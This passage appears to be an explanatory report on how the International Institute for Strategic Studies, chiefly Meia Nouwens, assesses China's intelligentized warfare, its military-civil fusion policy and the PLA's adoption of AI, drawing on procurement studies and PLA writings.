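# The International Institute for Strategic Studies on China's military AI and military-civil fusion

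## What are intelligentized warfare and military-civil fusion, and what has the IISS written about them?

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) is a London think tank that studies armed forces and international security. Its China researchers often write about two ideas in their work on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for a future kind of war in which artificial intelligence (AI) shapes weapons, intelligence and command. Military-civil fusion is China's national strategy of developing its civilian and military technology and industry together. Fusion is a large part of how China's leaders hope to build a force that can fight an intelligentized war.

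Meia Nouwens wrote or co-wrote the institute's main texts on both subjects. She is its Senior Fellow for Chinese Security and Defence Policy and leads its China Programme. According to her Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) profile, she specializes in Chinese defence policy, military modernization and the defence industry, and previously worked for the European Union's diplomatic service in Taipei and Wellington.

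### From mechanized to intelligentized war

Xi Jinping, who leads the party and chairs the commission that commands the PLA, has ordered three military transformations, which Nouwens defines in her chapter of Frohman and Rausch's *The PLA's Long March toward a World-Class Military* (2025). Mechanization gives the whole force modern equipment built to common standards. Informatization connects that equipment in a network so that units can access and share data. She defines intelligentization as "the integration of emerging technologies across the PLA". This could cover almost any new technology, but she treats AI as the most important.

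Suppose the PLA wants to find and sink an enemy warship in a busy stretch of the Pacific. In a mechanized force, a patrol aircraft searches with its own radar, its crew radio the warship's position to base, and a destroyer or bomber goes out to attack. By the time the attacker arrives, the warship may have moved fifty kilometres.

An informatized force loses less time. Satellites, drones and coastal radars feed one shared picture, so a missile battery on land can fire at a ship that the battery's crew never detected. But human analysts still work out which of several hundred contacts is the warship, and staff officers choose the weapon.

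In an intelligentized force, software does most of that work. It compares images, radar tracks and radio emissions, identifies the warship among the merchant ships, predicts its course and proposes which unit should fire. Drones may continue the search on their own if the enemy cuts their link to shore. Chinese military writers differ on how much the officer in charge would still decide, and the more ambitious imagine a "command brain", an AI system that would help commanders understand a battle and choose what to do.

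Intelligentized warfare appeals to the PLA because of its speed. Nouwens explains in the Frohman and Rausch volume that PLA thinkers picture modern war as "systems confrontation", in which a side wins by wrecking the networks that hold the enemy's forces together, rather than by bringing more men and guns as in the past. They expect such fighting to move faster than people can observe, orient themselves, decide and act. *Emerging technology dominance* (Nouwens and Legarda, 2018) cites two Chinese writers, Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, who made the more extravagant prediction that "brain supremacy", the ability to damage an enemy's thinking, would replace dominance over land, sea and air as the aim of war.

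Ideas like these entered the PLA's teaching around 2020. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) dates the change to *The Science of Military Strategy 2020*, a text from China's National Defense University that made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. Informatization had shaped PLA thought since the 1990s.

### The target dates and the 2022 Party Congress

At the 2017 Party Congress, Xi set deadlines for the PLA to achieve basic mechanization and improve its informatization by 2020, complete its modernization by 2035 and become a "world-class" military by the middle of the century. Most writers give the last date as 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Nouwens writes that in 2020 Xi indicated that mechanization, informatization and intelligentization should advance simultaneously to meet a new goal for 2027.

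So the stages overlap, and their order reflects what each depends on more than when each begins. AI needs the shared data that informatization supplies, but Xi had told the PLA to start intelligentizing before it finished informatizing. In early 2023, Soare, Singh and Nouwens judged in *Software-defined Defence* that the PLA had still not finished informatizing.

Frohman and Rausch write that Xi has instructed the PLA to be capable of invading Taiwan by 2027. Their source is a Reuters report of a warning by the head of the CIA, so the claim rests on American intelligence and not on a published Chinese order. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026), an article from the US Marine Corps University, describes a more demanding goal, the ability to annex Taiwan in the face of US intervention. Both versions set a deadline for readiness and do not amount to a decision to invade in 2027.

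The term "world-class" is even vaguer. Evan McKinney, another contributor to the Frohman and Rausch volume, concedes that Chinese sources do not always define it clearly, and the editors find that those sources treat the US armed forces as the model. Soare and colleagues put the official window for intelligentization at 2020 to 2049, which gives outsiders no year in which they could say that the PLA had missed its target.

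Every five years the Chinese Communist Party's general secretary delivers a report to the Party Congress that sets priorities for the whole state. In the 2022 report, which Soare and colleagues quote, the leadership told the PLA to study "informatised and intelligent warfare and the laws that govern it" and to draw up new strategic guidance. It called for a larger proportion of "new-domain forces" and faster development of "uninhabited, intelligent combat capabilities", meaning drones and other unmanned systems with some AI in them. It also called for a better-coordinated information network and more high-tech training.

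The quoted passages contain no quantities or deadlines. Soare and colleagues treat the report as a sign that a fully intelligentized force was still an aspiration. That seems right, because leaders do not usually call for faster development of a capability their army already has.

### Military-civil fusion and the older integration

Chinese leaders wanted civilian and military industry to help each other long before they spoke of fusion. Tobin, Goldman and Kurata, in the Frohman and Rausch volume, trace the earlier policy to the early 1980s, when the state encouraged military factories to make civilian products. By the 2001–05 five-year plan, the party was promoting industrial systems that could serve both markets. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, adopted the word "fusion" in 2007. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and in January 2017 took charge of a new central commission to run it.

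Soare and colleagues describe military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe* in Chinese) as more ambitious than civil-military integration (*junmin jiehe*). Integration tried to create links between the two sectors, while fusion aims to join them so closely that both industries together drive economic growth and military development. In its national AI plan of 2017, for example, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for shared data repositories, test datasets and service platforms that civilian and military developers could both use. Much of this concerns dual-use technology, which has civilian and military uses from the start.

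That distinction is less clear in practice, since Chinese officials kept using both terms after 2007. Nouwens and Legarda did not make it in 2018. They write mostly of "civil–military integration" and mention in passing that China's own name for the policy is "civil–military fusion". They print the Chinese characters for *ronghe* beside that name. The 2023 paper translates the same term as fusion and contrasts it with integration. "Integration" in the 2018 paper should therefore be read as fusion, and the change of wording does not imply that China switched policies in between.

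From around 2017, according to Tobin, Goldman and Kurata, party leaders began to speak less of fusion and more of an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", a broader scheme for mobilizing all the state's resources. They argue that this change marks an intensification of fusion rather than a retreat from it, because the party has gone from talking about the strategy to building the system it was meant to create. The 2022 Party Congress report gives their argument some support, since the leadership still promised to "share resources and production factors between the military and civilian sector".

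### The three main texts

The IISS and the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German research institute where Helena Legarda worked, jointly published the 2018 paper in December. Nouwens and Legarda wrote it for European policymakers, with recommendations for the European Union and its member states. They thought the debate on Chinese technology focused too much on the United States, and that the EU had no coordinated strategy to promote or protect its own dual-use technologies.

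The paper covers AI alongside space, cyber, quantum technology, automated systems and robotics. Nouwens and Legarda end their accounts of these fields with questions to watch, such as whether China would start using autonomous vehicles in its national military exercises. They also briefly discuss how China acquires foreign technology, by means ranging from joint ventures to industrial espionage.

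The IISS then published *Software-defined Defence* alone in February 2023. Simona Soare and Pavneet Singh wrote it with Nouwens, and it covers China, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Soare and colleagues use "software-defined defence" to mean building forces around software and shared data. Designers separate sensors from weapons, software from hardware and data from any single application, then connect them in networks that they can keep updating. New software can add a function in weeks or months, whereas new military hardware takes about a decade to do the same.

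The authors write mainly for Western defence establishments, and especially for Europeans, whom they urge to close a gap with the United States. The section on China is about five pages long. In the acknowledgements, they thank the government, industry and academic experts who gave them interviews and advice, and name no funder.

The National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), an American research organization, published the latest and most detailed text, *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens 2025), on 27 October 2025. Nouwens wrote the chapter as an IISS scholar, but it is not an IISS publication. It began as a paper for a 2024 conference that NBR hosted with an institute at the University of Virginia and the China Strategic Focus Group of US Indo-Pacific Command, the American military headquarters for the region. NBR mentions its funders in the book's front matter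 but does not list them.

The whole chapter is about AI, especially its use in command and control (the people, procedures and systems through which commanders decide and give orders). Nouwens asks what PLA writers expect from the technology, whether their thinking matches Western accounts of it, and which weaknesses they admit. Her intended readers plainly include American officials, since she closes by suggesting that further research could help identify targets for US trade restrictions.

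The three papers address different questions and audiences and use different evidence, so together they are not a consistent measure of change over time. For the prediction about "brain supremacy", Nouwens and Legarda relied on news articles by the American journalist Bill Gertz. By 2025 Nouwens was citing dozens of articles from the *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, and from Chinese journals. Some of the increase in detail between 2018 and 2025 therefore reflects closer reading, not only a more advanced PLA.

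Nouwens has done other related work at the IISS. According to an older biography, the Lowy Institute's *Meia Nouwens*, she contributed material on China to *The Military Balance*, the IISS's annual survey of the world's armed forces, and jointly led a China Security Project with MERICS. USCC's *Meia Nouwens* (2023), a biography from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, adds research on the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of digital infrastructure abroad. In the 2023 paper, Soare and colleagues also draw on earlier IISS research, which found that all five countries they study, including China, were struggling to manage military data.

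### What open sources can show

All of this work relies heavily on open-source evidence: official plans, military newspapers, academic articles, procurement notices, air shows and parades. This evidence is most useful for understanding China's intentions. A Party Congress report states authoritatively what the leadership wants. A *PLA Daily* article is weaker evidence because, as Nouwens warns, its author may be giving a personal view even when they work at a military institute.

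For evidence closer to real equipment, Nouwens uses a count of public contracts, based on procurement notices, that the PLA awarded between April and November 2020. AI-related equipment and systems made up 1.9 per cent of the total. Her tables list the source as Margarita Konaev and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, although Frohman and Rausch credit Nouwens with tracking the contracts in their introduction.

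The figures for each service are hard to reconcile with the overall share of 1.9 per cent. The Strategic Support Force, which then handled space and cyber operations, awarded the most AI-related contracts, 65, but these were only 3.9 per cent of its contracts. The Ground Force awarded 58, or 8.5 per cent, and the shares for the Navy, Air Force and Rocket Force fall between those two. All five shares are well above 1.9 per cent, which is possible only if the total includes other buyers or the two sets of figures were counted differently. Other researchers cannot easily check this, because the original dataset is no longer accessible. Even a perfect count would cover only eight months of public purchases six years ago. It would leave out secret contracts and would not show whether the goods arrived and worked.

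Air shows are useful for learning about prototypes. At the Zhuhai show in 2022, state companies displayed the Wing Loong 10 drone in colour, and Soare and colleagues infer from this that it may already have entered service. Another drone, the FH-97A, appeared only as a mock-up. A computer-generated film showed it flying alongside crewed J-20A stealth fighters, which is evidence of an idea about how to fight. Soare and colleagues could not tell whether the PLA would count all the unmanned machines on show as "intelligentized".

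None of this shows how many units use a system, or how well they use it. Nouwens says outsiders cannot accurately measure how far AI has spread through the PLA's forces. China has also restricted foreign access to its academic databases, so outsiders can see less than before, and what they can still see may not be typical. Foreign analysts regard American limits on chip exports as a serious obstacle for the PLA, but Nouwens found no such complaint in the Chinese articles she collected. She suspects the topic is too sensitive for the writers to raise.

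Open sources could make the PLA look more or less advanced than it is, because military writers may present hopes as programmes, while secrecy hides real progress. Soare and colleagues think the PLA is probably further along than open sources suggest, but doubt that it fields fully intelligentized capabilities. This is a reasonable guess, though they cannot observe how much the PLA's actual progress differs from what open sources show.

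To get around this problem, Nouwens proposes watching civilian technology. If Chinese hospitals come to rely on AI that helps doctors make decisions, a military version for commanders may soon follow, and progress in computer games could likewise suggest progress in combat simulation. But hospitals get new data from patients every day, whereas the PLA, as Soare and colleagues point out, has very little data on current wars. Success in hospitals would therefore be good evidence of Chinese software engineers' ability, but weaker evidence of what the PLA could do with their methods in a war.

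## How does the IISS say military-civil fusion works, and does it deliver?

Nouwens and Legarda gave the institute's fullest account of fusion in 2018. They described a top-down system in which the party picks the technologies it wants, and the state uses money, regulation and foreign know-how to build Chinese companies that can supply them to civilian customers and to the PLA. They concluded that this gave China "a clear advantage" over Europe and the United States. Later evidence, some of it from the IISS, supports their description better than their conclusion.

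### How the state builds a supplier

Robotics shows most of the steps. Planners wanted Chinese-made industrial robots to take 50 per cent of the home market by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. At least 21 cities and five provinces pledged a combined $6 billion in subsidies. Chinese firms could buy technology they lacked, as the appliance maker Midea did in 2016 when it took over Kuka, Germany's best-known robotics company.

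In other industries the state also limited foreign competition. Public buyers favoured domestic firms, and special Chinese standards and data rules made it harder for foreign companies to enter the market. To sell cloud computing, for instance, a foreign company needed a joint venture with a Chinese partner. State banks and investment funds gave favourable terms to "national champions" such as Baidu and Tencent, companies that the government backs to lead their markets. Nouwens and Legarda also list joint research, the recruitment of scientists from abroad and industrial espionage among the state's tools.

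They cite an estimate that Beijing had announced 1.7 trillion renminbi (about $250 billion) since 2014 for strategic industries and the purchase of foreign technology. The amount announced may differ from the amount spent, and it covers whole civilian sectors. Soare and colleagues later cited an estimate by Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold that China's public investment in AI research alone was a few billion dollars in 2018, well below earlier guesses. Nobody outside China has a figure for the military part.

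Most of this is ordinary industrial policy that a country could pursue without an army. The 2018 paper describes fewer specifically military steps. In December 2017 the security company 360 opened a centre to build cyber defences for military use, under the authority of Xi's new Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development. The Strategic Support Force signed agreements with universities and software companies. The government made it easier for private firms to enter the defence industry, and one of them, Guangdong Hongda Blasting, showed a supersonic cruise missile at the 2018 Zhuhai air show.

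### Three cases

Nouwens and Legarda's examples vary a good deal in how much military use they document.

In 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) flew what it called the world's largest swarm of fixed-wing drones, using commercial aircraft from a private company, Skywalker Technology. Chen's *Chinese defence firm claims drone formation world record* gives the number as 119. That figure came from CETC through the state news agency Xinhua, which gave no place or date for the flight. A major PLA supplier did obtain aircraft from a private firm, which is the aim of fusion, but the flight was only a demonstration.

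A CETC research institute later tested drones that were much closer to being weapons. According to the South China Morning Post's *China tests swarm of ‘suicide drones’ launched from a truck and helicopters*, the company released a video of the drones taking off from a light tactical vehicle and from helicopters. They resembled an existing Chinese attack drone. Skywalker is known to have contributed to the earlier experiment, but no evidence links its aircraft to the later weapon.

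In the second case, a Chinese railway firm, CRRC Times Electric, bought Dynex Semiconductor, a British maker of high-power semiconductors, in 2008. Nouwens and Legarda write that these chips were "reportedly fundamental" to the electromagnetic catapults for a new Chinese aircraft carrier. Unlike the purchase, this military use is only reported. The purchase is also an awkward example of fusion, because it came seven years before Xi made fusion a national strategy and a railway company has its own uses for high-power electronics.

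Dynex may be better evidence of how China acquires technology than of how fusion works. The American think tank CNAS (2021) makes a similar distinction, arguing that technology transfer can contribute to fusion but that many transfers, legal and illegal, involve no one openly linked to it.

The quantum satellite is the weakest military example of the three. The Austrian physicist Anton Zeilinger first proposed it to the European Space Agency, but he complained that the agency's procedures were so slow that it never reached a decision. He took the idea to China and worked with his former doctoral student Pan Jianwei, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China launched the satellite in August 2016.

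Nouwens and Legarda call this "a clear case" of cooperation that produced systems the PLA then used. But they do not identify any PLA use of the satellite, and elsewhere in the paper they write that military operations had not yet made actual use of quantum technology. In 2018 the satellite had only potential military value, since quantum cryptography could one day protect military communications, and they should have said so.

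### What they wanted Europe to do

Only 12 EU member states had any mechanism for screening foreign investment at the time, and the EU-wide scheme then under negotiation would have left the final decision to national governments. Nouwens and Legarda wanted stronger screening, and proposed that if all the members could not agree, a smaller group should coordinate its own rules and let others join, with EU research money as an incentive. They also recommended better defences against cyber espionage and tighter export controls, based on a definition of "dual-use" that Europe would share with countries such as the United States and Australia.

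Screening might have stopped the Dynex sale, but it would not have fixed the slow European funding that led Zeilinger to leave. The authors proposed tackling that problem with an EU fund for dual-use research, an assessment of which technologies Europe's economies and armed forces would need, and more technical education. They wanted scientific cooperation with China to continue, but asked the EU to decide which fields were too sensitive to share and to write clear rules on data and patents for the rest.

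They also advised Europe not to copy China's system, even though they said it gives China a clear advantage. Their reason was that the EU, which divides powers between Brussels and its member states, could not run such a system.

### The 2017 AI plan

The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 is the best official statement of what fusion should mean for AI. Its general principles, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), include the "co-construction and sharing of military and civilian innovation resources". Under the plan, research institutes, universities, companies and military manufacturers are to communicate regularly. Civilian researchers are to join major defence projects, and technology is to move in both directions, so that military AI is also put to civilian use. The plan calls for common technical standards and open sharing of research platforms and bases. The military applications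 it names are command and decision-making, "military deduction" (roughly, simulation and war-gaming) and defence equipment.

That paragraph contains no budget, deadline or number. The State Council did set numerical targets for the civilian industry. It wanted a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion renminbi by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. An official could check whether China had met those targets, but it is hard to see how anyone would check whether military and civilian bodies had shared enough data.

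The State Council ranked China second in the world for AI papers and patents and called it a leader in voice and image recognition. But it admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and had shortcomings in high-end chips, key equipment, materials and software. Military-civil fusion does not help much with chips that neither the military nor the civilian sector can make. The State Council also said that the supply of top talent was "far from meeting demand", and that infrastructure, regulations and standards all needed urgent improvement.

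The translation also shows an error in the 2018 paper. Nouwens and Legarda wrote that China aimed to overtake the West in AI by 2025. The plan aimed for "some technologies and applications" to reach a world-leading level by 2025, and for China to become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Soare and colleagues described the 2025 goal accurately in 2023.

### Does the confidence in top-down control survive?

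By 2023 the institute was giving more space to the obstacles. Soare and colleagues take three from Tai Ming Cheung, a scholar of China's defence industry: the industry's monopoly structure, a fragmented bureaucracy and weak procurement. Historically, only state firms were allowed to compete for most major weapons contracts, and the PLA usually awarded those without competition. A start-up with a better targeting program can't sell it if the only customer always buys from the same conglomerate. Fragmentation makes this worse, because one office may disregard an agreement made with another.

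Andrea and Mauro Gilli object on different grounds. They argue that imitation, reverse engineering and cyber espionage have limits, so China cannot always turn the foreign advances it obtains into something its defence industry can build. Engineers working from a stolen design still lack the experience its developers gained from earlier versions that failed.

These barriers weaken the most confident part of the 2018 argument. Nouwens and Legarda thought all the major Chinese technology companies had been quick to embrace fusion. They contrasted this with the United States, where Google had withdrawn, after its employees objected, from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to interpret images and video. The comparison shows that an American company can refuse the military more easily than a Chinese one can, but not that willing Chinese companies get contracts or that the PLA gets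 better software from them. The Pentagon also kept Maven going without Google, and Soare and colleagues call it the department's flagship AI system for analysing intelligence.

Nouwens and Legarda had noticed part of the problem. They wrote that state firms still dominated the defence sector and that bringing them together with private companies "remains a challenge", but they gave this little weight in their conclusion. The State Council also wanted less central direction of AI than the 2018 paper suggests, since one of its stated principles was to let the market lead and let companies choose their technical path.

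The 2023 paper keeps part of the earlier view. Soare and colleagues credit a "national and top-down effort" with solving some of China's problems by 2022, though they concede that detailed information is mostly unavailable. This leaves the modest claim that the party can direct money towards a technology and get many organizations to work on it. There is now some data on the separate question of whether the PLA then buys from them.

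### Who sells AI to the PLA

The best public evidence comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the American research centre that produced the count of 2020 contracts Nouwens used. In September 2025 McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They identified the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and a person decided cases where the two disagreed. Their broad definition of "AI-related" covers drones, virtual-reality trainers and data processing as well as AI models, but excludes medical systems.

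1,560 organizations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations, and sorted them into three groups. A "nontraditional vendor" is a company that reports no state ownership. The table gives their results, except that the number of state firms and their contract total are calculated from the study's other figures.

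| Type of supplier | Organizations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average disclosed contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The newer vendors won nearly half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the disclosed money, while state firms won about a quarter of the contracts and 63 per cent of the money. CETC, the company behind the drone swarm, won 90 contracts, more than any other state firm, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92. Among the newer vendors, only iFlytek Digital, which sells speech-processing and decision-support software, won at least 20.

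This evidence partly supports both IISS papers. Private companies and civilian universities do sell AI to the PLA, as Nouwens and Legarda expected. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets to test drones. The state firms' hold on the larger contracts fits the 2023 paper's account of an industry that still protects its incumbents.

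The typical private supplier, however, is much smaller than the national champions in the 2018 paper. Of the 243 nontraditional vendors, 208 had less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed to invest. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, including 73 between 2015 and 2017 alone, when Xi was promoting fusion. McFaul and colleagues do not attribute this increase to the policy, because China's civilian technology industry was also booming in those years.

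McFaul and colleagues are less careful about competition. They found that nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for and state firms won 63 per cent, and they think this challenges the idea that state firms face little competition. But they calculated these rates only for organizations that had won at least twice, and each notice names at most three bidders. More than 2,200 other organizations bid and won nothing. These rates can't be used to estimate a newcomer's chances, which could be far worse than 61 per cent.

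The data also has larger gaps. It excludes classified contracts, and the disclosed values total $535.5 million over two years, against a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. McFaul and colleagues did not classify the 1,222 organizations that won a single contract, so the split in the table covers only a little over half of the awards. Purchases also provide no evidence about the shared datasets and research platforms in the 2017 plan, since the PLA could buy from hundreds of private firms without letting any of them see its data.

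In *Modernizing a giant*, Dupont-Sinhsattanak (2025) studied the finances of listed Chinese companies, along with several cases, and was less hopeful about private firms. He found that fusion made the state firms more efficient and gradually let private firms in, but mostly as suppliers to the conglomerates, which still receive larger subsidies and are the only firms that can assemble advanced weapons. This is compatible with the CSET results, because most of the notices record direct purchases by the PLA and so would miss much of the work that private firms do as subcontractors.

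Sichuan Tengden, a company founded in 2016, complicates his finding about who can build weapons. It sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases of a firm outside state ownership supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system. Tengden's founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, where he helped design two fighters, and two provincial-level governments put large sums into the company. Tengden is a success for fusion, but it owes a lot to the state industry that fusion was supposed to open up.

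## How far does the IISS think the PLA has got with AI?

The PLA's purchases show that it wants AI and can find companies to sell it, but it is harder to tell whether its units would fight differently as a result. In February 2023, Nouwens and her IISS colleagues judged that the PLA had many uncrewed machines and experiments, but probably not the AI-run operations that its writers imagine. She reached the same conclusion in October 2025. Evidence from 2026 shows the PLA trying to buy more of that technology, but not how well any of it works.

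### The 2023 findings

Drones were the most visible evidence for Soare and colleagues. Besides the aircraft already described, the 2022 Zhuhai show included the Tian Ying, a drone that might one day fly from aircraft carriers. Older reports suggested that the ground forces had converted some existing equipment to run without crews, and the navy was testing underwater vehicles. But an uncrewed machine need not contain much AI, since a drone can be steered by remote control or follow a preset route.

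Pilot training is better evidence, because a unit reportedly used the software. In mid-2020 the air force of the Central Theatre Command, one of the PLA's five regional commands, had some of its top pilots fight AI opponents in a simulator. An air brigade had built the simulator with research institutes, and data from the exercises was used to train the AI further. Soare and colleagues rely on a single report for this and give no results, so it is unclear how well the AI flew or whether the pilots improved.

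The IISS's evidence on big data is thinner. A forum on the subject in 2019 drew 500 leaders from across the PLA. Two years later Rong Jiuhua, who commanded the armed police in Hebei province, told the *PLA Daily* that he had led a team using image maps to improve his corps's command system. This shows some local experimentation, but Rong was describing his own project to the army's newspaper, so his account is hardly neutral.

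Soare and colleagues thought it "unlikely" that the PLA fielded fully intelligentized capabilities, partly because its data was so poor. Lu Bin, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had described military big data as low in quality and either incomplete or false. Machine learning finds patterns in examples, so if a navy has photographed foreign destroyers only in clear weather, software trained on those photographs may fail to recognize the ships in fog. Stealing data does not necessarily help. The FBI linked the PLA to the 2017 hack of Equifax, an American credit agency, but credit records are no use for training software to identify ships.

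Unfinished informatization makes the problem worse. Suppose a navy radar and an air force drone both detect a ship but record its position in incompatible formats. No program can combine the two records until somebody connects the systems. A single brigade can still train an AI opponent on its own data, so the PLA could have a sophisticated flight simulator and still be far from intelligentized war.

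In April 2024, Xi dissolved the PLA's Strategic Support Force and divided its work among an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, which runs the networks that carry the PLA's data. The change suggests that he considered those networks important and was unhappy with the old arrangement, but it does not by itself make any two systems compatible. It also makes comparisons harder for outsiders, because the Strategic Support Force had the most AI contracts in the 2020 count.

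Soare and colleagues' 2023 judgement is cautious. It would be difficult to prove wrong because nobody has defined when a capability becomes "fully" intelligentized. Their finding that weak data and networks were holding the PLA back is more useful because later evidence could contradict it.

### What Nouwens added in 2025

Nouwens cannot measure the PLA's overall progress with AI in her chapter in the Frohman and Rausch volume, but she writes that the PLA has so far used the technology mainly in weapons and support work. The 2020 contracts fit this account, since all five services sought intelligent or autonomous vehicles but only two sought AI for command, control and communications.

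She thinks the PLA is probably using AI to predict when equipment will need repair, or will soon start, because companies already sell similar software to civilian customers. On the PLA's use of AI for intelligence, she relies on Jacob Stokes, an American analyst, who judged in February 2024 that the PLA was probably using basic AI for some surveillance tasks and that China had not yet developed fully autonomous lethal weapons. China could have developed such weapons since then.

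The military parade in Beijing in September 2025 also featured uncrewed aircraft and large uncrewed submarines. As at Zhuhai, the PLA chose what to show. Observers could not tell from seeing a submarine on a lorry how it would navigate underwater or choose a target.

AI-enabled command is the next step, which Nouwens places on an "(albeit distant) horizon". She found few purchases of such systems, and the Chinese articles she read describe it as an aspiration and give no timetable for it. A 2022 *PLA Daily* article does give a timetable for the United States, with an initial intelligent combat system by 2035 and full integration by 2050. Nouwens suspects that such dates influence the PLA's own plans. That is plausible, but one Chinese academic's account of American intentions is weak evidence for a Chinese schedule.

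### What a command brain would do

PLA writers describe a system that would link the whole process of command, from collecting intelligence to planning missions. Suppose a commander has to stop enemy supply ships from reaching a port. A command brain might work as follows:

1. Satellites, drones and radars collect data. Small computers on or near these sensors process some of it on the spot, in case the enemy cuts their links to headquarters.
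2. The system converts the data into a common form and works out which reports concern the same ship, so that one tanker seen by three sensors does not become three tankers.
3. It identifies the ships, estimates how dangerous each escort is and predicts where the convoy will go.
4. It matches the targets with available weapons and drafts several plans, perhaps one that uses missiles immediately and another that waits for submarines.
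5. It simulates the plans and presents the commander with their likely results.
6. The commander chooses a plan, and reports from the attack go back into the system to update the picture.

According to the *PLA Daily* articles that Nouwens read, a person would take part throughout at first, and later the system might act alone. In a 2019 article, writers from the Academy of Military Science proposed different rules for different levels of war. Machines would run most tactical tasks, such as air defence, because people react too slowly, but people would keep direct control of special operations and other politically sensitive missions.

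The same writers would give AI part of the command of whole campaigns, including choosing targets and even appointing and removing campaign commanders. They would keep only strategic decisions firmly with people: when to start or end a war, how to allocate strategic resources, and whether to use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

Nouwens points out that this scheme does not account for how a tactical decision could have strategic effects. For example, an automated air-defence battery might start a war by shooting down an American patrol aircraft, even though the scheme reserves the decision to start a war for China's leaders.

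Other proposals are much more speculative. One article suggests connecting the system to commanders' brains so they can keep commanding while they sleep.

Some companies already market their products as command brains. Defense One (2025) described Tianji, a cloud-based "decision-making brain" that the Chinese firm U-Tenet developed for planning operations and analysing intelligence. Because a product exists, the idea is less remote than Nouwens's articles suggest, but buyers can learn little from the name about how many of the six steps the software can perform.

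### Can simulation replace war?

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so few of its serving officers have experienced one. Nouwens writes that the PLA already uses simulation to practise fighting. Officers can study the decisions made in recreated historical battles or test a plan against a simulated enemy, and staff can rehearse who reports to whom. She infers from the emphasis on rehearsal that the PLA was still working out its command procedures after its reorganizations.

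PLA writers want the same exercises to train the command brain. An AI system would compete against officers on a virtual battlefield, which would give the officers practice and produce training data that developers would use to improve the system.

The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* reports that researchers at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College built a "virtual commander" and gave it supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. They modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, personalities and flaws, and kept it confined to the laboratory. This is one of the few reported cases of an AI system commanding simulated Chinese forces.

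Simulated data can replace real data where engineers already understand what they are simulating. They can measure a radar's range and a missile's turning speed, then use those measurements to generate thousands of realistic engagements. But the simulator has to rely on somebody's guess about how an American admiral would respond to losing a carrier, and an AI that plays a million games against that guess may learn only how to beat it.

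Using Chinese officers as opponents doesn't solve this problem. If they have never fought a war, the AI learns their untested habits, and the next group of officers picks them up from the AI. Real exercises can correct some mistakes, such as overestimating how quickly a unit can move, but the participants don't face an enemy who is trying to kill them.

Other analysts have similar doubts. The FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that China has turned to AI as a substitute for combat experience and that this creates serious risks. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) adds that treating AI as a shortcut may hide weaknesses in training and in cooperation between services. Simulation probably does make officers better at procedures, but the PLA would be wrong to count those officers, or the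 software they trained, as experienced.

### The obstacles Nouwens names

Almost all the papers she consulted cite a lack of accurate, relevant military data as a problem. PLA writers also worry about the reliability of neural networks, whose mistakes people cannot always predict, and about bias in the training data, which an enemy might also corrupt deliberately. Two authors warned that a command system so dependent on data could become the "Achilles heel" of the whole force.

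Political control is another difficulty, because the PLA serves the party and a command brain would have to recommend actions that both win battles and suit the party's aims. Some Chinese writers fear that foreign data would bring in foreign political assumptions. Nouwens points out that Chinese models may have unwelcome tendencies too. An American think tank tested DeepSeek's model on foreign policy questions and found that the model tended to recommend hawkish responses, especially where Western countries were involved. Developers could train a military version to behave differently, but they would first have to decide how aggressive the party wanted it to be.

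The PLA is also short of people and money. One author wanted commanders to learn more science, attend technical conferences and work in "commander + scientist" teams. In 2019 a naval writer called the available funds "extremely limited" and advised the navy to decide which ocean data it needed before paying to collect it. PLA researchers disagree about how involved humans should be in decisions. They fear too much human involvement would slow the system and too little would make it unpredictable.

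Chinese researchers complained that only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's training data was in Chinese, which puzzled Nouwens, since Beijing already restricted access to ChatGPT. The complaint has dated quickly, because the PLA has since shown interest in several Chinese language models. These may process orders in Chinese well, but they do not supply the missing data about combat.

### What the PLA has asked for

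The best newer evidence comes from requests for proposals, the documents in which a buyer describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used a dataset of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They read a large subset by hand, concentrating on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. The dataset comes from the same American research centre as the studies of contract awards.

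Many requests resemble parts of a command brain. The PLA wanted software to combine data from different sensors, identify ships and submarines, and forecast political tensions from news and social media. One system was supposed to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another request was for rapid translation of Ukrainian texts and images, which might help the PLA learn from the war in Ukraine.

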